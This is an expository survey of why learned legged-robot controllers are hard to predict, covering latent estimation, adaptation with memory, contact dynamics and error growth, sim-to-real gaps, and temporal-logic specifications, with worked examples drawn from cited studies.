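Teacher-student training lets a robot without a friction sensor use a different gait on ice than on concrete. Kumar and colleagues did this training in two phases.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies the true physics as a vector e of 17 numbers. An encoder network μ compresses it to 8 numbers, z, and the policy uses them along with the robot's state and its previous action:

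z = μ(e)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z)

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so z comes to encode the information about the physics that is useful for choosing actions. This policy, called the teacher, can't run on a real robot because e isn't available there.

The second phase trains another network, φ, to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of walking. The true z is known at every moment in simulation, so training reduces the squared difference between it and the estimate, ẑ. The developers collected the training data while the robot walked using φ's own estimates, which were poor at first. Data from only the teacher's smooth walking would not have included the stumbles that φ's mistakes cause. The policy combined with φ is the student, and ẑ is called a latent estimate because it stands for something the robot does not observe.

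Kumar and colleagues require only that ẑ lead to the right action, even if it is not physically correct. It need not distinguish the weakened motor from the heavier load if the same correction suits both. On the real robot, the policy had no failures on sand, mud and tall grass, and it succeeded in 70% of trials down the steps of a hiking trail.

Miki and colleagues also gave the teacher perfect knowledge of the terrain. Their student learned to copy the teacher's actions from a noisy and sometimes wrong height map. Its recurrent memory held the latent estimate, which they call a belief state. In one test, they put a foam block in the robot's way. The sensors registered a solid object, so the robot prepared to step onto it, but the foam gave way. The researchers decoded the belief state and saw the estimated terrain change as the foot met the foam. To a bystander, a step onto solid wood and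 a step onto foam would look the same until contact.

### Memory that lasts for seconds

A controller can detect a heavy load from half a second of history, but it may need more to find a new way to walk. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which uses past inputs directly. Because it has six layers and processes inputs in segments of 128 steps, its output can depend on inputs from up to 896 steps ago, about 18 seconds at 50 cycles a second. Its weights stay fixed while it adapts.

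In simulation, the researchers tested LocoFormer on ten robot models that were not in its training set and scored their progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99, and a recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer reached 0.37.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated larger changes on physical robots. When they locked one knee of a walking Go2, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, the robot stepped in place until it began to swing its thighs widely and move forward. This took seven to eight seconds according to the main text, but "tens of seconds" according to a figure caption. The paper does not report how many attempts were made, so it is unclear how often such recoveries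 happen.

In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) fitted a Go2 with an arm and trained a separate network to estimate the probability of a fault in each of the 12 leg joints from the last few observations. In simulation, the network identified the faulty joint about 0.05 seconds after the fault began. With one joint severely weakened, the robot survived 91.8% of trials on average, compared with 67.7% without the fault estimator and 37.5% for an earlier controller not designed for faults. When the joint lost all torque, the survival rates were 80.8%, 52.5% and 29.4%, respectively.

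### An illustration: two robots, one posture

Suppose that two robots run the same frozen network and each carries one remembered number, h, that rises when a foot slips. In every cycle, 50 times a second,

h ← 0.95h + 0.05s

where s is 1 during a slip and 0 otherwise. The network chooses a step length of 30 × (1 − h) centimetres. Robot A has not slipped, so its h is 0. Robot B slipped for ten cycles, which raised its h to 0.40, and has since walked normally for half a second. Its h has fallen to 0.11.

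At this moment the robots have the same posture, joint speeds and command. The short joint histories in a list like ANYmal's would also match, since they cover only the last few steps of computation. But robot A takes a step of 30 centimetres and robot B takes one of 26.7 centimetres. A person who photographed both robots, measured every joint and had a full copy of the network could not tell which robot would take the shorter step unless they had seen the slip or could read h.

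In this toy example, the difference fades to less than a millimetre within two seconds. A real recurrent memory has many more numbers and no such simple rule for forgetting. The policy in *SleepWalking* (2026), which controls walking without terrain sensors, has a memory of 256 LSTM units, each of which carries two numbers from one cycle to the next.

Liu and colleagues show a large difference of the same kind when running their policy on a real robot that balances on two legs without ankle motors. The robot fell in the first trial. A record of the fall stayed in the network's context, and by the third trial the robot walked stably and withstood pushes, even though the network's weights had not changed.

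### Three things called adaptation

Papers use "adaptation" for three different processes, and a person needs different information to predict the controller's next action under each one.

| Process | What changes during use | What the next action depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with memory | The memory | Weights, present inputs, contents of the memory |
| Online estimation of physical parameters | A short list of estimates | Weights, present inputs, current estimates |
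| Weights that change after deployment | The network itself | The weights as they are now, plus any memory or estimates |

If a controller has fixed weights and a memory, engineers can in principle predict its actions exactly, provided the robot records its memory or every input since the last reset. But the memory is hard to interpret. When Liu and colleagues averaged their policy's internal activity over many simulated runs, the activity for four humanoid designs looked alike during the first second and had separated into distinct clusters by five seconds. An engineer could use such clusters to tell which body the network had adapted to, but not where the robot would next place its foot.

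Explicit estimates are easier to inspect. A technician can read the 12 fault probabilities in Zhong and colleagues' controller and learn that it treats the left front knee as broken. But the leg policy also receives 30 steps of past observations, so the probabilities alone do not determine the action. The eight numbers that Kumar and colleagues' controller estimates have no units and correspond to no single physical quantity. The estimator also updates ten times a second while the policy runs a hundred times a second, and the two share no clock, so calculating an action exactly also requires knowing when each estimate arrived.

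An estimate can also be wrong, and then predicting the robot's actions requires different information from predicting their result. Dai and colleagues estimated the friction of a simulated slippery floor from recorded walking, then trained a policy for that estimate. The estimate was 0.89 but the true value was 0.25, and the policy failed in every segment. A person could calculate what the robot would do from the policy, but would also need the true friction to predict that it would fall.

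When a controller adapts by changing its weights, an earlier copy of the network may no longer predict the robot's behaviour. The change can be small and kept separate from the original network. Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *SHOES*, put human shoes on a Go2 robot, froze its original network of about 190,000 weights, and trained about 5,600 additional weights to correct its output. Training took 30,000 control steps, or ten minutes at 50 steps a second. In simulation, the shoes cut speed in the commanded direction to 67.0% of the barefoot level, and the correction restored it to 93.5%. On the physical robot, they report results for only one command, walking backwards at 0.3 metres a second. The robot reached 33% of that speed before adaptation and 83% after it. Anyone who has the original network and the small file of corrections can reconstruct the new policy, and removing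 the corrections restores the old one.

Dai and colleagues changed the policy itself. They collected about 30 minutes of data on the real TRON 1, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and then retrained the policy inside that model. The original policy failed all five trials with the 15-kilogram load and all five on oiled plastic. The retrained policy succeeded in four of the five trials with the load and all five on the plastic. Such a model might also help forecast what a changed policy will do, but its predictions can be wrong if its data come from a single policy. One model built that way predicted steady walking for another policy that fell at once in the simulator. Using data from many different policies largely fixed this error.

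A controller can also learn from scratch on the robot itself. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a 60-kilogram four-legged robot began with all its learned weights at zero and was walking at 0.3 metres a second after about 40 minutes. It completed all five trials without falling. The method also adjusts the weights of the reward terms during learning, so the scoring formula at minute 5 differs from the one at minute 40.

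When people correct a policy during use, the order of their corrections matters. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had three scripted users take turns correcting a simulated delivery robot and a simulated arm. They could reproduce the deployed policy exactly by starting from the original network and repeating the logged updates in order. The log held each session's corrections, random seed and number of training steps. When they removed one user and replayed the remaining sessions in shuffled order, the delivery robot's policy ended up further from the correct one than when they kept the order. So a list of everything people have taught a robot does not determine its behaviour, and few owners of a working robot would have the full log.

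### A steadier outcome from less regular steps

A site manager may not care how the robot steps as long as it arrives, and adaptation can make its arrival easier to predict. In Dai and colleagues' simulation with the heavy load, a controller using Kumar and colleagues' method of estimating from history completed 70% of the segments, compared with 3% for one trained with narrow randomisation. When Tsuruhara and colleagues simulated four stranger kinds of footwear, including skates, adaptation cut the average fall rate from 55.4% to 6.3%. These experiments did not test people's predictions, but it is plainly safer to guess that an adapted robot will stay up.

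A robot must vary its movements to get the same outcome in different conditions. If it carries 15 kilograms and still walks at the same speed, its motors must produce different torques than they would without the load, and its posture may have to change as well. A robot that repeated the same leg motion on every floor would be easy to predict, but it would eventually fall. An adaptive robot adjusts its steps to each floor, which makes them harder for a person watching nearby to predict.

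I think the reply holds for the manager once the robot has settled, and much less for the person standing beside it.

The robot's behaviour is hardest to predict in the seconds after a change. The Go2 with the locked knee first tipped forwards, and the one without lower legs marched on the spot before it found a gait that worked. An operator is also likely to step in and reach for the robot during those seconds.

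The 70% figure for estimation from history is an average of three training runs whose results had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so two robots trained the same way could differ widely in how reliably they carried the load.

People care about more than whether a robot stays upright. When Miki and colleagues tested ANYmal on wooden steps up to 30.5 centimetres high, its most common failure was to dodge the step sideways, which keeps the robot upright but takes it off the expected path. Zhong and colleagues had their damaged robot pick objects off the floor and place them on tables of three heights. When a leg is faulty, the robot limits how far its body tilts, which protects its balance but shortens its reach. In 180 physical trials, it stayed upright in 164 and placed the object in 139. With a locked joint and the highest table, at 90 centimetres, it stayed upright in 14 of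 20 trials and placed the object in 9.

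## Why small physical differences can change what the robot does

An engineer who has the frozen network, the contents of its memory and the simulator it was trained in still cannot calculate the real robot's exact path, because measurements of the starting state are imperfect and the simulator only approximates the real physics Φ. These errors matter more if the motion magnifies small differences than if it shrinks them, and walking can do both.

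### A foot that lands early

While a leg swings, it moves smoothly, and a small difference in its position usually stays small for a moment. When the foot hits the floor, its downward speed drops to zero almost instantly, and the equations of motion change because the ground now pushes on the foot. Engineers call such a system hybrid. *Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) describes a hybrid system as a set of modes, each with its own equations, plus a condition that triggers each switch between modes and a rule for how the state jumps then.

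The jump rule alone does not show how a small difference will develop, because two slightly different motions also reach the ground at different times. In between, one robot already follows the equations for standing on that leg while the other still follows those for swinging it. In the simplest case, as Kong and colleagues' analysis implies, the timing adds a difference of roughly

(rate of change after contact − rate of change before contact) × difference in landing time

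For example, if a foot comes down at 0.5 metres a second onto a floor 5 millimetres higher than the one in the simulator, it lands 10 milliseconds early, which is half a control cycle. If the ground force changes the body's acceleration by 10 metres per second squared, the early landing changes the body's speed by 0.1 metres a second. If this isn't corrected for half a second, the body ends up 5 centimetres from where it would have been, which is ten times the error in the floor height.

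An impact can also remove differences. Kong and colleagues imagine dropping a cloud of balls onto a slope, where they land without bouncing. The balls then all lie on the surface, so they no longer differ in their distance from it, but they are still spread out along the slope. The saltation matrix calculates both effects for small differences, and some designers of two-legged walking controllers use it to choose motions that impacts disturb less.

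Mistimed contact happens on real robots. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot landed smoothly in simulation, but on the real robot the speed of one calf joint spiked because the foot touched down late. The controller used model predictive control, so late contact disrupted its plan directly, but the legs of a robot with a learned policy are subject to the same mechanics.

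### Collisions with more than one answer

Most robot simulators treat the robot's body and the floor as perfectly rigid, which works tolerably for one contact at a time. When two contacts happen almost together, such as a heel and a toe hitting the floor, the result can depend on which comes first. Halm and Posa (2021) explain in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* that simulators commonly can't predict this order accurately.

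Their simplest example is a phone that falls flat and hits the ground with two corners. The same fall has three physically reasonable outcomes. If the left corner hits first and grips, the phone rotates until the right corner hits, then pivots about that corner with the left one in the air. If the right corner hits first, the mirror image happens. If a simulator resolves both impacts together, the phone comes to rest.

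Two impacts almost never happen at exactly the same instant, but Halm and Posa point out that a single impact can leave the outcome ambiguous when other parts of the body are already touching the ground. Every ordinary walking step meets this condition. In their example, a simple walker with two stiff legs puts its front foot down, and a standard method for modeling contact allows three results: the back foot lifts, slides or stays put. The legs are 156 degrees apart, almost a split, so the example shows that the ambiguity is possible but not that it is common. *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts* (2019) finds a similar ambiguity in another leg model, where both feet stick if the impacts are resolved together and one lifts off if they are resolved one after the other.

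Simulators usually hide the problem by choosing one outcome with a rule of thumb, such as symmetry or the greatest loss of energy. A network may then practise a motion that works only for that outcome. Halm and Posa instead approximate the full set of possible velocities after the impact, so that a controller can prepare for all of them. *A Propagative Model of Simultaneous Impact* (2017) looks for conditions under which the outcome is unique and raises the possibility of controlling a robot's posture at impact to meet them.

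When a real phone hits the ground, its slight tilt and the brief squashing of its corners determine what it does next. The rigid model leaves out the squashing, so it can allow more than one outcome for the same fall. A user whose simulator shows only one outcome has no warning that others are possible in the model.

### How fast an error grows

Mathematicians have shown that no algorithm can answer every long-run question about idealised switching systems. Forecasts of a robot's path usually fail much sooner, for the more ordinary reason that small errors grow. The standard measure of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent λ, which *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as

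λ = (1/t) × ln(separation at time t / separation at the start)

A positive λ means that two nearby motions separate exponentially, and a negative one means that they converge. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state, and the largest usually dominates. Rearranging the formula gives the time for which a forecast stays useful:

prediction time = ln(largest tolerable error / initial error) / λ

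One example without a controller is a weight on top of a light one-metre pole that is hinged at the floor and balanced upright. Near the balance point, errors grow at a rate of √(9.81/1), or about 3.1 per second. The table gives the time until an error in the weight's position reaches 10 centimetres.

| Initial error | Time to reach 10 cm |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.7 s |
| 1 mm | 1.5 s |
| 0.1 mm | 2.2 s |
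| 0.001 mm | 3.7 s |

These times apply when the initial speed error matches the position error in the way that makes both grow fastest. If the weight starts at rest 1 millimetre off balance, the time is 1.7 seconds instead of 1.5. In both cases, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 0.7 seconds. A ten-second forecast would require an initial error of a few millionths of a nanometre, close to the width of a proton.

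### What feedback repairs

Unlike the pole, a walking robot corrects itself. If a motor at the pole's hinge pushes back in proportion to the lean and the speed of the fall, λ can become negative. When λ is −2 per second, a 10-centimetre error shrinks to 1.4 centimetres in one second, so the forecast improves with time.

To study walking, engineers often compare the robot's state at the same point in each step, such as when a certain foot lands. An error that shrinks by 30% with every step falls below 3% of its original size after ten steps, while one that grows by 20% with every step becomes about six times as large. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) argues that a neural network can learn corrections that shrink errors from step to step, even across contacts with the ground, if its training data include the states just before and after the feet land.

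But feedback corrects only the errors that the controller senses and is trained to correct. For example, the Go2 network of Kordos and colleagues receives no information about the robot's position in the room. If a stumble moves the robot 20 centimetres to the left, the policy can restore its balance and speed, but it has no position information to guide the robot back to its original line. The same is true of the timing of the steps, unless a clock sets it.

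This is why a person may be able to predict a robot's balance and average speed but not its footfalls. Recovery steps are even harder to predict. If two copies of a robot are walking at the same speed but half a step out of phase when someone pushes both to the left, one has its left foot free to catch the fall and the other has its right, so they may need quite different movements to stay up.

### Divergence under trained policies

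Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast errors grow when trained networks control simulated bodies. In one test, a network controlled Walker, a flat, two-legged figure. They changed only the starting angle of its torso, by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 control steps, the runs had clearly separated, and their total rewards also differed.

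The results depended on the task. With no control, every system tested had a largest exponent of zero. Two common training methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, produced policies that shrank errors when balancing a pole on a cart. In the walking and running tasks, every method tested produced policies that magnified errors.

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) added a simulated humanoid and policies trained with PPO. The table combines exponents from both papers. The last column applies the prediction-time formula to an error that grows ten thousandfold, at which point it may be as large as the motion itself.

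| Task and training method | Largest exponent, per control step | Steps to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart, Dreamer V3 | 0.025 | 370 |
| Walker walking, PPO | 0.046 | 202 |
| Walker walking, SAC | 0.066 | 139 |
| Walker walking, Dreamer V3 | 0.161 | 57 |
| Humanoid walking, SAC | 0.192 | 48 |
| Humanoid walking, SAC with extra training | 0.003 | 2,700 |

The Dreamer V3 method learns a model of its surroundings and trains a policy inside that model. In a pole-balancing task, the policy earned 979 of 1,000 possible points, so the pole almost always stayed up. But the pole never settled, and runs that started close together drifted apart within the small region where the score is high. An observer could safely predict that the pole would stay balanced, but not which way it would lean.

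For one SAC policy that controlled a walking figure and did well on average, tiny changes to the starting state led to large differences in total reward. No one could have predicted from the policy's average score which starting states would lead to poor results. A humanoid trained with SAC also fell over in one of the runs shown in the 2026 paper.

Young and Pugeault trace the divergence partly to the reward. The humanoid's walking reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so many arm and leg movements score equally well, and the policy has no incentive to return the limbs to any one of them. The extra training in the table's last row rewards the policy for matching its own best recorded run in every quantity it observes. With this training, the humanoid's exponent fell to about a fiftieth of its former value, and its score rose slightly, from 920 to 940.

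The paper reports roughly tenfold improvements for both SAC and PPO, but its figures do not support the PPO claim. Walker's exponent while walking rose from 0.046 to 0.053, a change well within the margin of error. The PPO humanoids had low exponents from the start, but they scored only 28 out of 1,000 on the walking task, so their exponents give no information about walking.

I would not apply any of these numbers directly to a real robot. Both papers' measurements come from simulation, and the policies in the 2024 paper were trained without sensor noise. Policies for legged robots are usually trained with pushes and noisy readings, which may teach them to shrink errors that the policies in these papers magnify. The exponents are per control step, so they can't be compared with the pendulum's rate per second without converting them.

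### Chaos, randomness and ignorance

"Random" and "chaotic" mean different things, and which one describes a robot affects what would improve a forecast of its behavior. People tend to use either word for any robot that surprises them.

A chaotic system magnifies small differences while its motion stays within bounds. It follows a fixed rule, so starting it again from exactly the same state would produce exactly the same motion. The upright pole is unstable but not chaotic, because it falls and stops. Better sensors make it possible to predict a chaotic system further ahead, but each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only the same amount of time.

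In a random system, the same action taken in the same state can lead to different next states. PPO also adds randomness during training by drawing each action from a bell curve. An observer who knew the present state perfectly could therefore still predict only the probabilities of what happens next.

People can fail to predict a robot's actions simply because they lack information about it, even when its behavior is neither chaotic nor random. The two robots that remembered different slips, for example, looked alike only to someone who could not read their memories. In such a case, one more sensor or a better log may be enough to make the robot's actions predictable.

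In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) note that a legged robot's path can differ between runs even when it receives identical actions, which they attribute to randomness in the real world. Some of what looks random may instead have a cause that the observer doesn't know about, such as a grain of sand under a foot.

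### Where the simulator and the robot differ

Even with the exact starting state, a forecast can be wrong if it uses the wrong physics. Motors are among the largest sources of the sim-to-real gap. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. Real motors have friction and limits, which change the timing and strength of the forces at the feet.

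Bjelonic and colleagues measured some of these differences. One of Tytan's hip joints resisted acceleration about four times as much as they expected from the motor and its software, partly because the leg's inertia seems to have been higher than the design drawings indicated. On both Tytan and ANYmal, commands took effect 7.5 milliseconds late. At ANYmal's top joint speed, a joint turns almost 4 degrees in that time.

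The size of the gap between simulation and the real robot also depends on the task. The ANYmal policy that could not walk forward reliably without a motor model could still turn on the spot. Another ANYmal policy, with a good motor model, ran at about 4 metres a second in simulation. On the real robot it peaked near 3 because the battery could not supply more than 32 amperes, a limit that improving the leg model would not have revealed.

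Terrain also affects how a robot moves. Simulating soft ground takes a lot of computation, so many policies train on rigid floors and then fail on carpet or grass. In *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a four-legged robot whose policy had trained on rigid ground drifted strongly to one side on a bridge that moved up and down, while policies that had trained with vertical ground motion went mostly straight. Simulations can also underestimate how well a gait will work. One bounding gait performed poorly in simulation but was stable on the real moving bridge.

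Errors in the robot's estimate of its own velocity can also change what it does. A simulator can give the network the exact velocity, but a real robot has to estimate it from its joint and motion sensors. If the estimate is off by 0.05 metres a second, a policy that keeps the estimated velocity exactly at the commanded value will still leave the robot half a metre from where it should be after ten seconds, even though every reading on the operator's screen looks right.

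The gap between simulation and reality varies from robot to robot. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) reports that it is considerably larger on its developers' own robots than on commercial ones, whose makers supply simulation files and tune the hardware. Even a small mismatch in a joint can carry over into the body's motion and the forces on the ground, according to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026).

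Dao and Fern correct a simulator by comparing how often each joint takes each position and speed, and how often the policy issues each command. They ignore the order of these events, so the simulator doesn't have to reproduce any one path. To test this, they gave a simulated Go2 six friction and inertia values and tried to recover them from its movements. Without noise, comparing the joint readings moment by moment worked almost perfectly. With strong random torques and small timing shifts, that method was wrong by 86% on average, while Dao and Fern's was wrong by 19%. The timing shifts explain part of the difference, but the test supports the view that a gait's long-run statistics are easier to reproduce than its path.

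They then tied a spring to one hind leg of a real Go2 and had it walk for four seconds at a time, during which a typical command should have moved it 2 metres. Under the original policy, the robot drifted more than 2 metres off course and failed completely when commanded to walk to one side. They recorded just over four minutes of walking, corrected the simulator and trained the policy further, which reduced the worst drift to about 0.4 metres. In a narrow corridor, a robot that far off course could still hit someone.

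## What a goal written in temporal logic settles and what it leaves open

A site manager who cannot predict a robot's exact path can still write down limits on it, such as a corridor the robot must stay inside or a dock it must reach by a certain time. Temporal logic gives these limits an exact meaning, so a computer can check a recording of a run to see whether the robot kept to them. Predicting from the limits what the robot will do within them is much harder.

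### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from statements that are true or false at each step of a run, such as "the robot is at the charger". Somebody has to decide when each statement counts as true, for example when the laser scanner measures a distance of less than 20 centimetres. The logic combines these statements with "not", "and" and "or", and with a few operators for time.

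| Formula | Read as | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next a | a is true at the next step |
| F a | eventually a | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a | always a | a is true now and at every later step |
| a U b | a until b | b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that |

The logical "until" is stricter than the everyday word. If a guard is ordered to wait until the phone rings and it never does, the guard obeys by waiting forever. The corresponding LTL formula is false in that case, because U requires the second statement, here "the phone rings", to come true at some point.

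A formula can also leave the order of visits partly open. F(kitchen and F fridge) requires the robot to visit the kitchen and, at that moment or later, the fridge. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a formula for these two places still permits earlier visits to the fridge. If the robot can be at both places at once, a single moment can satisfy both requirements.

Nested operators express ongoing requirements. GF *a* means that *a* is true infinitely often, and FG *a* means that *a* is always true from some point on. G(*a* → F *b*), where the arrow stands for "if … then", means that every request *a* eventually gets a response *b*.

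Even specialists can make mistakes with these symbols. In the tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) give a formula for an office robot that should, among other duties, avoid a floor coated with epoxy. The printed clause is "not G epoxy", which means "not always on the epoxy", so a robot would satisfy the clause even if it drove all over the epoxy, as long as it left once. The authors surely meant "G not epoxy".

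### Distances, deadlines and a score

LTL has no built-in distances or deadlines, but signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators include a time window, so F[0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds".

Suppose a cleaning robot has to return to a dock near a staircase. For 30 seconds it must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the stairs, and at some moment within those 30 seconds it must be within 0.2 metres of the dock:

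G[0,30](stairs ≥ 0.5) and F[0,30](dock ≤ 0.2)

STL can also give each run a score, called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. For a threshold, the score is the margin, here the distance to the stairs minus 0.5, or 0.2 minus the distance to the dock. "Always" takes the lowest margin in its window, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. These are four invented runs:

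| Run | Nearest to stairs | Nearest to dock | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the dock and stays | 0.90 m | 0.05 m | +0.15 |
| Touches the dock after 12 seconds and drives away | 0.90 m | 0.05 m | +0.15 |
| Cuts the corner by the stairs, then docks | 0.45 m | 0.05 m | −0.05 |
| Stops just short of the dock | 0.90 m | 0.25 m | −0.05 |

The first two runs get the same score, although the second robot is far from its dock when the owner looks for it. "Eventually" only requires the robot to touch the dock once. The last two runs also tie, because a margin of 5 centimetres counts the same at the top of a staircase as in front of a dock.

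The obvious repair is to add "and remain there for 5 seconds":

G[0,30](stairs ≥ 0.5) and F[0,30] G[0,5](dock ≤ 0.2)

A robot that touches the dock and drives straight off now fails. The goal still allows a robot to dock from second 10 to second 15, leave, and drive down the stairs at second 31, when the first requirement has lapsed. It also allows the robot to circle the room for 29 seconds before docking, hit the dock at full speed, or stop 20 centimetres short for the whole five seconds, with its charging contacts touching nothing. An engineer who notices these gaps can close each of them with a longer window, a speed limit or a statement about charging current.

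*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) distinguishes reaching a place, written F, from reaching it and staying there, written FG. The goal "FG dock" is stricter than "F dock", but it has no deadline, so a robot that wanders for a year before docking for good still satisfies it.

### A set of paths, not a plan

*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) defines a task specification as a finite description of a set of behaviours that lets a computer easily check whether a given behaviour is in the set. A specification usually permits many sequences of states, unlike an MPC controller's plan.

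Many different paths can satisfy the same specification. Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left cell of an empty 6 by 6 grid and must reach the top right cell within 10 moves, going up, down, left or right. It has to make 5 moves right and 5 moves up, in any order, so there are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 permitted paths. The specification gives no reason to expect one of them over another.

Suppose someone leaves a bucket in the bottom right cell. Only one of the 252 paths passes through that cell, the one that follows the bottom edge and then the right-hand edge, so the claim "any robot that meets this specification will miss the bucket" is false. A person who checked 20 different paths at random would have a 92% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the bucket stood near the middle, two cells to the right of the start and three up, 100 paths would hit it and the problem would be easy to find.

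A specification guarantees the goal only if every path it permits reaches the goal. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) applies this standard to a simulated game of capture the flag, where a specification is valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. The study's participants judged validity correctly less than half the time. A claim about one particular controller covers only the paths that controller can produce, but checking it requires analysing the controller as well as the formula.

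### The robot that never leaves its charger

Tumova and colleagues' office robot has to recharge periodically, which they write as GF recharge. This means that at every step, the robot must be charging then or at some later step. If being at the charging station counts as recharging, a robot that parks there on the first day and never moves again satisfies this part of the formula. The formula doesn't require the robot to leave between charges, although "keep going back to the charger" would imply that in English.

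A parked robot can still satisfy a goal written as a request and a response. G(battery low → F charger) requires the robot to eventually reach the charger whenever its battery is low, but a parked robot's battery never runs low. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives a test for it. In a grid world with holes in the ice, the agent has to reach a goal, avoid the holes, and visit a "reset" cell some time after any visit to an "act" cell. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same reward. One visits "act" and later "reset", while the other avoids "act" altogether. The test checks whether a successful path would still satisfy the formula if the agent could never visit "reset". The second path would, because it never visits "act" and so never triggers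 the reset rule. Likewise, the parked robot's run would satisfy the battery rule even if the robot could never reach a charger after running low.

To make the office robot move, Tumova and colleagues' formula also requires GF kitchen, which means the robot must visit the kitchen infinitely often. Together the two clauses force it to travel back and forth forever, but they set no deadlines, so the time between kitchen visits has no limit.

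### Turning a formula into a training signal

PPO needs a numerical reward at every step, but a temporal logic formula is only true or false of a whole run. Engineers have two main ways to get a reward for each step from a formula.

An automaton is a small program that tracks progress. For a robot that must keep visiting two offices, Manganaris and colleagues draw an automaton with three states, which advances as the robot reaches each office and returns to its starting state after both. The robot can earn a reward each time the automaton returns to that state. The policy also needs the automaton's state as an input, because the right move in the corridor depends on which office comes next. The state acts as a small memory that people can interpret.

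Choosing the reward is difficult. Manganaris and colleagues recount that the first method of this kind, from 2014, took its rewards from a type of automaton. Later work proved that for some tasks, no reward based on that type leads to the best policy, and researchers then moved to other types. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a scheme of rewards and discounts in which the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Even that policy may violate the formula, because the highest achievable probability may be only 90% if, for example, the floor is slippery enough.

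The other way is to use the robustness score as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposed this because robots exploit imperfect hand-written rewards, and used it to teach a robot to place toast. The score varies smoothly, so a robot that still violates the formula gets a higher reward as it comes closer to satisfying it.

But a policy with a higher average robustness score can be less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one policy always keeps a margin of 0.1, while another has a margin of 0.4 in nine runs out of ten and −0.5 in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 0.31, so training on the average favors it even though it breaks the formula in 10% of runs. This may not happen often. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) reports two simulated navigation tasks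 in which training on robustness led to a higher probability of satisfaction than training on that probability directly.

Software often smooths the score as well, because an exact minimum depends on only one value at a time. A common soft minimum is a weighted average that gives low margins more weight:

soft minimum = Σ zₖ e^(−βzₖ) / Σ e^(−βzₖ)

Here the zₖ are the margins, and β sets how strongly the lowest one dominates. For margins of 0.4 and −0.1, the exact minimum is −0.1, which means a requirement is violated. The soft minimum is about −0.10 when β is 10. When β is 1 it is about +0.09, so the robot receives a positive score while breaking one of its two requirements.

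### Walking robots trained on formulas

Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a simulated Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google, on STL formulas. Some set limits on joint torque, tilt and body height. Others describe the gait. At low and medium speeds, for instance, diagonally opposite legs should move together, and above 1.7 metres a second the robot should bound, with all its feet off the ground for part of the time. The software scored each formula over the last 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, and combined the scores into a reward:

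r = w₁ tanh(safety) + w₂ tanh(speed tracking) + w₃ tanh(gait) − effort penalty

The weights lie between 1.0 and 1.3. Like any weighted sum of rewards, this one penalizes violations but doesn't rule them out. The function tanh squeezes each score into the range from −1 to 1, so going from a slight safety violation to a gross one lowers the reward by at most 1.3 per step. A robot can offset some of that loss by tracking its speed better.

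The formulas made the gait easier to anticipate. The robot used the intended gait at all nine test speeds. Its average speed stayed within 15% of the commanded speed in every run up to 2.0 metres a second and in 70% of runs at 2.1. For comparison, the researchers trained a robot with an ordinary reward written by a language model. It met the same speed criterion in every run at 1.3 and 1.6 metres a second, but used the wrong gait.

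Changes of gait were less reliable. When the command rose from 1.5 to 1.75 metres a second, the switch to bounding succeeded in half the runs with a 10-step window and in none with a 30-step window. The reverse switch never succeeded with a 10-step window but succeeded in 85% of runs with a 20-step window. The robot had not trained for shallow stairs and climbed them in only 4 of 20 trials.

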